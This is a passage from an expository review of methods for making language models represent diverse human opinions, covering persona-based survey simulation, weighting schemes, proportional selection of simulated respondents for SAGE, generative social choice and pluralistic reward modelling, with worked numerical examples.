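Multiplying the separate shares for each attribute gives an estimate that 11.2% of Belgians are Christian men of working age with a university-level education. The estimate would be exact only if the attributes were independent, so that Christianity, for example, was equally common at every age and level of education. The researchers use this method because most countries publish the separate shares but not the combined ones.

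Some of these combinations are rare or impossible. The method removes those with a share of zero, uses a language model to filter out others that are unlikely to exist in the country, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Across all countries and questions, the language model filtered out about half of the combinations it checked.

In Belgium, the filter kept 29 groups. It rejected every group of university-educated Muslims and every group of Muslims over 65, although by the method's multiplication, university-educated Muslims under 65 make up about 2% of the population. It kept another group that makes up 0.015%. The shares imply that Muslims were 5.9% of the population before filtering, but they hold only 2.5% of the weight afterward. The paper acknowledges that the filter can exclude real minority groups.

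A small model then writes one persona for each remaining group, followed by one to three different opinions such a person might hold. The persona for university-educated Christian men is Pieter, a software engineer in Brussels. In one version, he thinks Germany dominates and neglects small countries, and in another, he thinks Germany's influence is about right. A second model answers the survey question once for each opinion, and its answer shares come from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters.

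The last step averages twice, first over the $m_i$ opinions within a group and then over the groups:

$$P(y) = \sum_i w_i \left( \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} P_{ij}(y) \right).$$

On a question about whether Pakistan should put the environment before economic growth, the persona for younger Muslim men has two opinions. One leads to 88% agreement and the other to 28%, so the group's figure is their average, 58%. Across all the groups, the method predicted 60% agreement, the same as in the real survey, while Modular Pluralism predicted 74%. The method's prediction was much closer than usual here, with a distance of 0.02 from the real answers, compared with an average of well over ten times that.

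The improvement over Modular Pluralism mentioned earlier ranged from 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model and the question set. The two sets were the international survey questions that Feng's team had used and the health questions among them. The table gives the distances for the full set, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
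| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Several opinions, no demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Demographic groups, one opinion each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Full method, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Full method, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

The demographic groups help, but they are not the main source of the improvement. Using several opinions without any groups beat Modular Pluralism on all four models and gave between a third and two-thirds of the full gain. Using groups with only one opinion each did worse than Modular Pluralism on three of the four models.

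The instruction to write different opinions probably explains much of this, because it builds disagreement into every group. The method has no information about how common each opinion is, so it counts them equally. A group that splits 90 to 10 can therefore look the same as one that splits evenly. Counting opinions equally should help most where people disagree, and the improvement was larger on those questions. Where no answer had more than 60% of the real responses, the method's distance with Mistral was 0.26, against 0.32 for Modular Pluralism. On the other questions it was 0.32 against 0.34. None of the baselines gives every option an equal share, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from spreading the answers out.

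Training on real survey answers can still work better than either method. On a held-out set of questions, a version of Mistral trained on real answer shares had a distance of 0.217, compared with 0.292 for *Demographic Pluralism*. The same training worked less well on the other three models, where *Demographic Pluralism* did better without training.

The researchers also checked for the cancellation Wu and Bodhwani describe. They used individual survey records to calculate the real answers for 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.211 for whole countries and 0.267 for the groups inside them. The groups are less accurate than the totals, as expected if some errors cancel, although small samples of real respondents also increase the groups' distance. Writing several opinions instead of one improved both by about 30%, which is good evidence that the better totals did not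 come from cancellation alone.

### Why equal weights did better

If the group predictions and the population shares were both correct, population weights would reproduce the national answers exactly. In the tests, equal weights did better than population weights on the full set with all four models, though only by 0.5% to 3%. On health questions, they did better with three models and virtually tied with the fourth. The researchers also tried giving smaller groups more weight than larger ones, but their formula makes each weight proportional to $1 - w_i$. With about 30 groups, these weights are almost equal, and the results were almost the same as with equal weighting.

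The paper's explanation is that errors tend to be larger for larger groups. In an invented example, a group with 80% of the population supports a measure at 0.4 and the other 20% support it at 0.8, so overall support is 0.48. If a model gets the small group right but estimates the large one's support at 0.2, population weights give 0.32 and equal weights give 0.50. Equal weights come closer because they reduce the effect of the error about the large group.

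The evidence for this explanation is weak. On the full question set, the correlation between a group's weight and its error was −0.006 in high-resource countries, 0.010 in the middle tier and 0.059 in low-resource ones. It was higher on health questions, but never above 0.137. The researchers also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers instead of the group's own, so an accurate prediction for a group that differs from the rest of the country would count as wrong. The population weights have errors too, since they come from multiplied shares and a filter that removes real people, so this was not a clean test of accurate population weights.

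The result does not support equal weights on grounds of fairness, because the test rewards a match with the national total, in which a small group counts for little. Equal weights also treat combinations of attributes equally, not people or communities. In the Belgian example, they raise the Muslim groups' share of the weight from 2.5% to 14%, well above the Muslim share of the population, and the share for people over 65 from 24% to 45%. Older people would have lost most of that extra influence if the statistics had divided working-age adults into three bands instead of one. This is the splitting problem again, with age bands in place of modules.

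On health questions, the improvement over Modular Pluralism was 16.1% in high-resource countries and 3.4% in low-resource ones. To save computing time, the researchers also tried keeping only the opinions with the largest population weights. Five opinions were enough to beat Modular Pluralism in most settings, and results usually levelled off at 20 to 30 opinions. A developer who looked only at the national score would therefore have little reason to keep the smaller groups. The paper calls equal weighting "not a universal fairness rule" and asks developers to check the choice of weights for the population they intend to serve.

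### Weights learned from survey answers

Another approach learns the weights from survey results instead of matching simulated people to real ones. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) create a pool of simulated people, which they call proxy agents, and look for a weighted combination whose answers match those of the real population. Their method needs the published answer shares for some questions, but no information about who gave which answer.

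The pool has up to 300 agents. A language model describes each one in a sentence or two, based on traits such as region, political ideology or attitude to risk. The agents answer part of a survey, and the system then creates more agents from the sets of traits that produced the most varied answers. Where nearly all the agents agree on a question, the system prompts a model for other traits that might divide people on it. The pool should be varied at this stage but does not have to resemble the population.

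The weights come from a regression. Let $r_{ik}$ be the share of real respondents who chose option $k$ on question $i$, and let $d_{j,ik}$ be 1 if agent $j$ chose that option and 0 otherwise. The method solves

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_i \sum_k \Big( r_{ik} - \sum_j w_j\, d_{j,ik} \Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j| \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The first term adds up the squared gaps between the real shares and the weighted agents' shares. The second is the penalty used in the lasso, a standard technique that gives many agents a weight of exactly zero. Because the weights must add up to one, their absolute values can sum to more than one only if some weights are negative. The penalty therefore discourages negative weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The researchers choose $\alpha$ by testing how well different values predict answers to questions left out of the fit. On a survey about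 trust in science, 58 of the 300 agents kept a nonzero weight.

The main test used 14 surveys of Americans on topics from guns to family life, and held back 15% of each survey's questions. The average squared error on those questions was 0.014, or a typical miss of about 12 percentage points per answer option. The typical miss was 16 points when a model invented 300 varied people, and 17 points with personas from Castricato and colleagues' PERSONA set. Both alternatives used the same regression, so the difference comes from the pool. One survey cost about 80 cents to simulate.

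On the trust-in-science survey, a plain average of the agents' answers had a squared error of 0.025, and weighting the same answers by regression reduced it to 0.010. But in *Demographic Pluralism*, the choice between equal and population weights changed the distance by 3% at most. The regression probably made more difference because it is fitted to real answers and can correct for the model's biases, while population shares contain no information about opinions.

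This advantage shrinks when the new questions cover different topics from those used to fit the weights. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights for the United States on general attitudes, religion and ethics, then predicted answers about politics. The squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.015 when they mixed the topics at random. The method may also need a capable model to play the agents. *Demographic Pluralism* reran it with four small open models in 19 countries and reported distances of 0.290 to 0.360, compared with 0.265 to 0.291 for its own method. In the original tests, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano more than doubled the squared error.

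### What the learned weights no longer mean

A good fit on answer shares doesn't identify the people behind them. Suppose 60% of a city supports car-free streets and 30% supports higher parking fees. Ann, a proxy agent, supports both measures. Ben supports only the streets, Carla only the fees, and Dan neither. These two sets of weights both fit perfectly:

| | Ann (both) | Ben (streets only) | Carla (fees only) | Dan (neither) |
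|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second set | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the first, 30% of the city supports both measures, while in the second nobody does. More questions would rule out many such combinations, but Wang and colleagues prove that if a population can be matched person by person, other sets of agents can match it too. A real population isn't made up of agents from the pool, so there is no true set to find. In simulations with an artificial population made of known agents, the regression identified the right agents, including those with small weights, when it had plenty of questions, but with few questions it selected different agents and predicted almost as well.

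An experiment with real data from Hong Kong shows the same thing. Agents written as people from Hong Kong had a squared error of 0.024 on the World Values Survey there. The researchers then took the answers of agents they had written as Americans and fitted new weights to the Hong Kong results, which gave a lower error. The American agents' answers were more varied, so the regression could match the Hong Kong results more closely. But an American agent's weight plainly isn't a share of Hong Kong's population. The agents written for Hong Kong still did better on the questions where the two places differ most, though both sets of agents leaned towards American answers on those questions.

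The printed formula allows negative weights, although the theory in the same paper assumes that there are none. So if an agent described as a retired farmer has a weight of 0.04, it does not follow that 4% of people are like him. A city could use such a set of agents to predict its residents' answers to another question on the same topic. But because the method works without personal data, the city could not treat the answers of agents who rent their homes as the views of renters, or check whether the method serves renters worse than owners.

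### From a distribution to a decision

All of these methods estimate how often people give each answer. Wu and Bodhwani separate this from deciding how a system should act on the answers, and even a perfectly accurate mixture is not enough to decide that.

Suppose that 45% of a city's residents most want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 25% want no change. A perfect mixture gives these figures, but the council can adopt only one plan. If exemptions are the second choice of everyone who prefers one of the other two plans, they beat broad expansion by 55 to 45 and no change by 75 to 25. If instead the residents who want no change rank exemptions last, because they expect people with connections to get them, broad expansion beats exemptions by 70 to 30. The first choices are the same in both cases, so the council cannot tell from the mixture which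 case applies.

The mixture also leaves out how much each resident stands to gain or lose. Some of the 25% may be unable to reach their homes without a car, while many of the 45% may care only a little. A council that knew all this would still have to choose a rule, such as taking the most popular plan, looking for a compromise, picking a plan at random with odds proportional to its support, or protecting whichever group would be worst off. These rules reflect different priorities, and better estimates of opinion don't settle which is right.

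Equal weights can make sense even when they are hard to defend as an estimate of opinion. For example, a tool that prepares residents for a public debate might deliberately give a small group as much space as a large one. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether they are estimating the distribution of opinion or changing it on purpose.

An assistant has the same problem as the council whenever a user wants a single recommendation. If it drew its answer at random from the mixture, it would tell a quarter of the people who asked about the streets that nothing should change, and those people wouldn't learn that three-quarters of residents wanted something else.

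## Choosing a few simulated people to speak for a population

When an assistant gives each user one answer drawn from a mixture of opinions, the user doesn't learn what the other opinions are. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) proposed simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), a system that would put several views into one answer and disclose whose views they are. It is meant for questions about what people ought to do or think. The model first picks a reference population that suits the question, which the user may be able to change. It then asks simulated members of that population for their judgments in free text and combines the replies into an answer that shows whom it consulted and how representative the result is. They argue on ethical grounds that a model should mirror society instead of steering people to a conclusion.

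*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether military service should be mandatory. The model might take the user's country as the population and ask simulated residents which considerations matter most to them. Some might stress defence, and others what young people give up to serve. The young people who would have to serve may think differently from the country as a whole, and a user can only take this into account if the answer names the population.

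Modular Pluralism consults the same six community models on every question. SAGE chooses different simulated people for each question from a much larger pool, because a person with typical views on conscription may have unusual views on organ donation. But SAGE depends heavily on the accuracy of its simulated people, which was uneven in earlier tests.

### A thousand simulations and ten replies

Consulting a thousand simulated people before each answer would be slow and expensive, and their replies would take up much of the text that a model can handle at once. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore reduce a population of millions to a pool of about a thousand simulations, and their system queries only about ten of them for each question. They call this selection routing.

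The condition for a good choice is a form of proportional representation. With ten places, a tenth of the people should be able to claim one place, a fifth two, and so on. The strength of a group's claim depends on how far its members agree. Suppose 200 of 1,000 residents all value some unselected reply at 0.7 or more, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with their own view. Then at least two of the ten selected replies must be worth 0.7 or more to somebody in the group. If the best reply they can all support is worth only 0.3 to some of them, those two selected replies need only be worth 0.3 to somebody in the group.

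To state this exactly, let $r_i(p,o)$ be the value that person $i$ places on reply $o$ to question $p$. There are $n$ people, a set $C$ of candidate replies, and $k$ places. A selection $Y$ of $k$ replies meets the condition if, for every whole number $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, every unselected reply $c$, and every group $S$ of at least $\ell n/k$ people,

$$\#\{\,o \in Y : r_i(p,o) \ge t \ \text{ for some } i \in S\,\} \ge \ell, \qquad \text{where } t = \min_{j \in S} r_j(p,c).$$

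Here $t$ is the value of $c$ to the group member who likes it least. The condition is called reward PJR+, after "proportional justified representation" in the theory of committee elections.

The condition is weaker than it may sound, because a selected reply only has to reach that level for one member of the group. In the example, a reply counts towards the group's share even if the other 199 people dislike it. Kraiczy and colleagues chose the condition because its geometric form is the strongest of its kind that methods of this type are known to be able to meet in every case.

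### Buying places from a budget

The selection algorithm gives every person the same budget and lets groups use it to buy replies. Suppose there are five places to fill and ten people, six of whom hold view A and four view B. Each person starts with a budget of 1, and each place costs $n/k = 10/5 = 2$. Everyone values replies that express their own view at 0.9 and other replies at 0.1.

The algorithm starts with a high threshold and gradually lowers it. A person backs a reply once the threshold has fallen to the value that the person places on it. As soon as the backers of an unselected reply have enough money left between them, they buy it. Here nothing happens until the threshold reaches 0.9, when all five purchases follow:

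| Place | View of the reply | Backers' budget before | Backers' budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 0 |

View A gets three places and view B two, in proportion to their support. The order of purchases doesn't matter here, because neither side can spend the other's money.

The numbers rarely divide evenly. Suppose 1,000 simulated Parisians split 66 to 34 on more car-free streets, as the city's voters did, and there are ten places, each with a price of 100. The 660 supporters buy six replies and have 60 left. The 340 opponents buy three and have 40 left. Neither side can afford the last place alone, so the threshold keeps falling until people from both sides back the same reply. A reply proposing an expansion with exemptions might well get the tenth place, if somebody in the pool suggested one.

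This always meets the condition. A group of $\ell n/k$ people starts with a combined budget of $\ell n/k$. If they all value a reply at $t$ or higher and it is never selected, then by the time the threshold reaches $t$ they must have less than $n/k$ left, or they would have bought the reply. So they have spent more than $(\ell-1)n/k$. Each reply costs at most $n/k$, so they must have helped pay for at least $\ell$ replies, each worth at least $t$ to a member who paid for it.

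The algorithm also has to be fast, since it runs while a user waits. Kraiczy and colleagues found a way to run it in time proportional to $n^2 \log n$, or roughly ten million basic steps for a thousand people. The published bound at the time was $k^2n^4$, or a hundred trillion steps for a thousand people when $k = 10$, though other researchers have since improved it too.

### Random choice and clustering

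A simpler idea is to pick people at random. Each view then gets its fair share on average over many questions, but a user sees the answer to only one. If we draw five of the ten people above at random, we get three with view A and two with view B 48% of the time. In 26% of draws, the four people with view B get more places than the six with view A. Larger pools have the same problem when there are few places. If 200 of 1,000 people hold a view and the system draws ten at random, that view gets fewer than its proportional two places 37% of the time, including 11% when it gets none.

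Another option is k-means clustering, a standard method for dividing points into $k$ groups. It represents each person's view as a point, looks for $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres, and picks the person closest to each centre. This covers the range of views well but largely ignores how many people hold each one. In an example from Kraiczy and colleagues, three representatives are chosen from six people. Four of the six share the same view, and the other two each hold a different one. k-means puts one centre on each view, which brings all the distances to zero. The group of four therefore gets one representative, although it makes up two-thirds of the population and should get two.

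Forcing the clusters to be equal in size doesn't solve this. Suppose nine people compete for three places. Three share a moderate view, and the other six form three pairs, one at each corner of a triangle around the moderates. The equal division that keeps distances within clusters smallest puts one moderate with each pair. The centre of each cluster then lies closer to the pair than to the moderate, so the method picks one person from each corner and nobody from the middle, although a third of the population shares the moderate view.

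### Choosing people before they reply

The budget algorithm as described needs all thousand replies before it can choose ten, so the other 990 still have to be generated. Kraiczy and colleagues instead estimate each person's views first, then generate replies only for the people the algorithm selects.

They do this with geometry. A model turns each reply into a direction in a space with many dimensions, $\psi(o)$, so that replies which appeal to the same people point in similar directions. Each person's preference on a question is also a direction, $\phi_i(p)$, and the value of a reply to a person is the cosine of the angle between the two:

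$$r_i(p,o) = \phi_i(p)^\top \psi(o).$$

A reply is worth 1 if it points in exactly the person's direction, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. If each simulation always gave its person's favourite reply, choosing first and simulating afterwards would select the same ten people as simulating everyone and then choosing.

Real simulations miss by some angle, which is the fidelity gap expressed in this geometry. The system also doesn't know people's preferences directly. Instead, a small, cheap model predicts the direction of each simulation's reply from the question and a summary of the person, and this prediction can be wrong as well. Let $\alpha$ be the largest fidelity gap in the pool and $\eta$ the largest prediction error. If a group large enough to claim $\ell$ places agrees on an unselected reply to within an angle $\beta$, then at least $\ell$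 of the selected replies lie within

$$\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$$

of some member's preference. Suppose the group agrees to within 20°, so that the unselected reply is worth at least 0.94 to every member. With a fidelity gap of up to 10° and a prediction error of up to 5°, the bound is 60°, and the guaranteed value drops to 0.50.

This is a worst case, and the actual selection will usually be better. But $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are the largest errors in the pool, so one badly simulated person in a thousand is enough to make the guarantee nearly useless. Calculating $\alpha$ requires knowing what the real people prefer, but researchers can measure $\eta$ by generating all the replies offline and comparing them with the predictions.

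### How many simulations a population needs

The results so far concern only the people in the pool. For everyone else, Kraiczy and colleagues prove a sampling theorem. Let $n_H$ be the size of the whole population, and suppose the pool is a random sample from it. To make the guarantee carry over with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2\,k\,n_H}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

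people in the pool. The slack $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the population that a group needs before its claim is safe. With ten places and a slack of 0.03, a group needs 13% of the population for a guaranteed place instead of 10%.

For eight billion people, ten places, a 5% chance of failure and a slack of 0.03, Kraiczy and colleagues report a sample of roughly 9,000, but the formula gives 15,997. The fraction inside the logarithm is $2 \times 10 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 / 0.05 = 3.2 \times 10^{12}$. Its natural logarithm, which the proof uses, is 28.79, and dividing that by $2 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0018$ gives 15,997. A sample of 9,000 corresponds to a slack of 0.04.

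| Slack | Simulations needed for eight billion people | Share of the population that guarantees one place in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15,997 | 13% |
| 0.04 | 8,999 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 5,759 | 15% |
| 0.12 | 1,000 | 22% |

The number of simulations needed depends little on the size of the population and far more on the slack. At a slack of 0.03, a city of two million would need 11,389 simulations, 71% of the number for the whole world. With a pool of a thousand, the paper's running example, the theorem protects only groups of 22% or more, over twice the nominal threshold.

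In practice, a random sample of a thousand people would probably do better than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem has to hold simultaneously for every group that could form around anyone's view. If one group, chosen in advance, makes up 13% of the population, it will make up at least 10% of the sample more than 99% of the time.

The theorem also loosens the quality of representation. If a group in the population agrees on a reply to within an angle $\beta$, the selected replies are only guaranteed to lie within $4\beta$. Agreement to within 20° then secures replies within 80°, which are worth as little as 0.17, and at 45° or more the guarantee is empty. Even this version assumes that the people in the sample give their true favourite replies, so a real system would have to add the simulation errors on top. (Kraiczy and colleagues also prove versions for stratified samples, and one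 in which the sample need not grow with the population at all if a few dimensions are enough to describe people's views.)

### Tests on Remesh and Reddit

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on politics and on personal advice. The political data come from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. In one session, 310 Americans recruited to match the country's demographics discussed the 2024 campus protests. The session had only four questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,000 more on related topics such as free speech and policing. A small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, simulated each participant using that person's demographics, written opinions and votes.

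The advice data cover 992 posts and 4,567 users from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model trained on such data simulated the users from summaries of their posting history. The time needed to check the condition grows exponentially with the number of places, so the researchers evaluated a subset of 300 users.

Kraiczy and colleagues compared the budget algorithm, run on predicted directions, with k-means on the same predictions and with random choice. The budget algorithm met the condition on a larger share of questions than either alternative, for every number of places from three to ten and on both datasets. All three did worse as the number of places rose. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest that more places entitle smaller groups to one, and that these groups are easier to miss when the predictions are slightly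 off. A fourth method, which generated every reply before choosing, met the condition every time, as the theory guarantees. The budget algorithm's failures therefore came from errors in the predictions, not from the selection rule.

These tests measure how well ten simulated people represent the other simulated people. The researchers had no record of how real people would value the replies, so they treated each simulated reply as exactly what its person thinks, which sets the fidelity gap to zero.

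Their own Reddit data suggest that the gap between simulated and real users can be large. When a real user blamed the poster, the simulation of that user took the poster's side 87% of the time. Suppose a fifth of real users blame the poster and the simulation makes no errors in the other direction. Then only 2.6% of simulated users blame the poster. Even a perfect selection rule would reproduce this error, leaving that view with no claim to any of ten places when it should get two.

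### Groups too small to claim a place

One of the Remesh questions was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors even if doing so slightly reduces returns. About 80% of the simulated participants said yes. With four places to fill, a group must make up at least 25% of participants to be entitled to one, so the 20% who said no were not. The budget algorithm met the condition by picking four replies in favour, all provided the fund stayed financially sound. The k-means algorithm picked three in favour and one against. It did not meet the condition because it chose outlying replies and gave the dense middle of the majority fewer places than its share.

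A user who wanted to know what people think would arguably learn more from the k-means selection. Its 75 to 25 split is closer to the real 80 to 20 than 100 to 0 is, and it includes the main opposing view, as an Overton-pluralistic answer must. When the number of places is small, meeting the proportionality condition is therefore not enough for either distributional or Overton pluralism.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller minorities when there are more places. With ten places and 1,000 simulated people, a place costs 100, and a group of 5% has a combined budget of 50, though the group might still get a place. If the other 95% agree among themselves, they buy nine replies and have 50 left, and the last place goes to a reply that people on both sides can tolerate. But this reply may not express the minority's view.

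To give a group of 5% a claim, the system would need 20 places, or 50 with a sampling slack of 0.03. Adding places would cost more and take longer, and in the tests the method became less reliable with every place added. The user could instead choose a narrower reference population in which the group makes up a larger share, but would have to know the group exists. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the number of places to whoever builds the system.

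They also leave the last step, turning the selected replies into one answer, to future work. This is risky because the large model in Modular Pluralism lost about half of the values in the comments it summarised. A writer model that receives nine replies for a policy and one against could easily produce "some people support this, while others oppose it", which omits the proportions. Kraiczy and colleagues caution against using their selection method without accurate simulations, estimates of confidence and a suitable interface.

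### Writing statements instead of choosing people

An older line of work pursues the same aim without picking individuals. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new statements, each meant to express the shared view of a large group. A new statement may suit the group better than anything one of its members said.

The process asks the model to predict how a given person would rate a statement, and to produce a statement that a certain number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. To choose five statements for 100 people, it first looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate as highly as possible, assigns it to those 20 and removes them from the group. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

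If the model answers these requests perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that each of the $k$ statements represents an equal share of the people, and that no group of $n/k$ or more people would all rate some other statement at a level $\theta$ or higher while each rates their assigned statement below $\theta$. The other statement can be any that could be written on the topic, whereas the condition for SAGE covers only replies from the pool. Fish and colleagues' condition also assigns each person to one statement, which shows whom each statement represents.

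The process was tried on abortion policy in August 2024. One hundred Americans described their views at length and rated five example statements. Given a person's other answers, GPT-4o predicted their rating of a held-out statement with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The process then produced five statements. Three supported a right to abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

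A new sample of 100 Americans rated these statements, and the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is stronger evidence than the SAGE tests provide, because real people judged the result. However, matching people to statements after seeing their ratings raised the figure somewhat.

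Much of the success also didn't depend on the full process. For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the participants' opinions and asked for five representative statements in a single request. Of the same 100 people, 78 felt excellently or exceptionally represented by these statements. The average rating was 5.15, against 5.31 for the full process. The difference was clearer in proportionality. Up to nine people jointly preferred a statement from the other set in the way the condition forbids for the single request, compared with up to five for the full process. Breaking the condition would have taken 20 people, so both sets passed this check.

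The process takes far more computation than SAGE. GPT-4o was poor at spotting groups of like-minded people, so the researchers used a separate clustering step to group them, drafted several statements per round and kept the best. Their set-up implies about 35 drafts and 2,300 predicted ratings for one set of five statements, not counting the requests needed for grouping. SAGE would need about ten replies from a large model, plus one prediction for each simulated person that takes little computation.

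The method in a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), costs even more. It limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so that each group controls a share of the text. In the paper's example, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everybody, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly divided. Under the paper's condition, the majority's view takes up nine-tenths of the available length. This is a possible answer to the problem of the final text that SAGE leaves open.

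Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving a town in Kentucky. Generating each set of statements took 31 to 65 minutes and required the model to process 10 to 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On a scale from 1 to 6, people's average predicted rating of their assigned statement was between 3.4 and 3.9, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for statements generated by a single request that included everyone's text. That is a bigger advantage than in the abortion study, but the ratings came from another GPT-4o prompt, and no participant checked them.

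An hour is acceptable for a city that consults its residents once a year, but too long for a chat. The slower setting also allows a safeguard. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the final statements alongside ones that other participants wrote, and that the organisers adopt the set only if the votes reveal no group with a justified complaint. SAGE has no equivalent because the people it represents never see the answer.

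## Training many groups' preferences into one model

A system that consults simulated people has to do so again for every new question. A developer can instead adjust the model's parameters once so that its ordinary answers reflect many people's preferences, without making replies slower or more expensive. But conflicting preferences can require changing the same parameters in different directions, so the result depends on how the training method combines them.

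### One score for people who disagree

Ordinary preference tuning fits one reward model to everyone's choices. If 60% of the choices favour reply A over reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, puts A's score $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ above B's. A hundred people could produce this result if sixty always choose A and forty always choose B, or if all hundred are nearly indifferent and each picks A six times in ten. In the divided population, either reply is wrong for a large group, while in the indifferent one few people mind which reply they get. The two datasets look the same unless someone recorded who made each choice.

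Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, but also the purpose the rater had in mind, or anything else that affects the choice and that the reward model never receives. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour reply $a$ over reply $b$, and $A$ is the set of all replies, then

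$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

This is a reply's average chance of beating a randomly drawn reply, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

Suppose raters rank three possible replies to the question about car-free streets. Sixty percent rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and no change last. The other 40% rank exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion last.

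| Reply | Against broad expansion | Against exemptions | Against no change | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Exemptions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| No change | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Exemptions get the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer broad expansion to everything else. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares puts exemptions about 0.31 above broad expansion, which implies that raters choose exemptions over broad expansion 58% of the time. In the data they do so 40% of the time. Exemptions may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks them last, but they win only because the data includes "no change". If raters had compared just the other two replies, broad expansion would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. Whoever decides which replies to compare can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

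Raters can also change the result. If the 60% claim to prefer no change over exemptions, the Borda count of exemptions drops to 0.43 and broad expansion wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. It is equivalent to averaging each reply's position in every person's ranking, so a first-place reply counts the same whether someone badly needs it or only slightly prefers it. In an example from the paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly well-off students. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reading about the grant costs 80% of users 1 point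 of benefit and gives the other 20% 10 points. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case. Numerical ratings could in principle, but raters use scales differently, and a rule that gives more weight to intense preferences would favour whoever has the most extreme ones. The learned ranking does agree with average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, but disagreement between groups seldom takes that form.

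Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reply explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness data, but 53% when it trained on both. The drop revealed the conflict without any data on which instruction each rater had followed. A second version, which ranked replies by the low end of their range, preferred a harmful reply to a safe one in 13% of attempts to trick it, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. A developer can use the ranges to see which replies are contested, but not which groups disagree. Ranking by the low end also penalises any reply that one group values highly and another dislikes, so it is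 better suited to safety than to representing many groups.

### Raising the worst-off group

If one reward model cannot describe several groups, a developer can train several. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between the score it would give a model tuned for it alone and the score it gives the model tuned on everyone's pooled choices. For a group $u$ that supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback, they derive a lower bound of the form

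$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; c\,\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\epsilon_u$ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from the others' and $c$ depends on the training set-up. With two groups, $\epsilon_u$ is the same for both. The bound for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback is then nine times the bound for the other 90%.

The theorem shows that pooled training gives a distinct group a model that falls short of its ideal. But when groups' ideals differ, any single model must fall short for at least one of them, so "impossibility" is a strong word for this result. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning several rewards does not determine what the one model should do, so they add a rule for dividing the shortfall among the groups.

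The method first sorts the raters into groups. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices overall. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Raters don't have to state their age or politics, but the data must show which choices came from the same person, and the developer must choose the number of groups.

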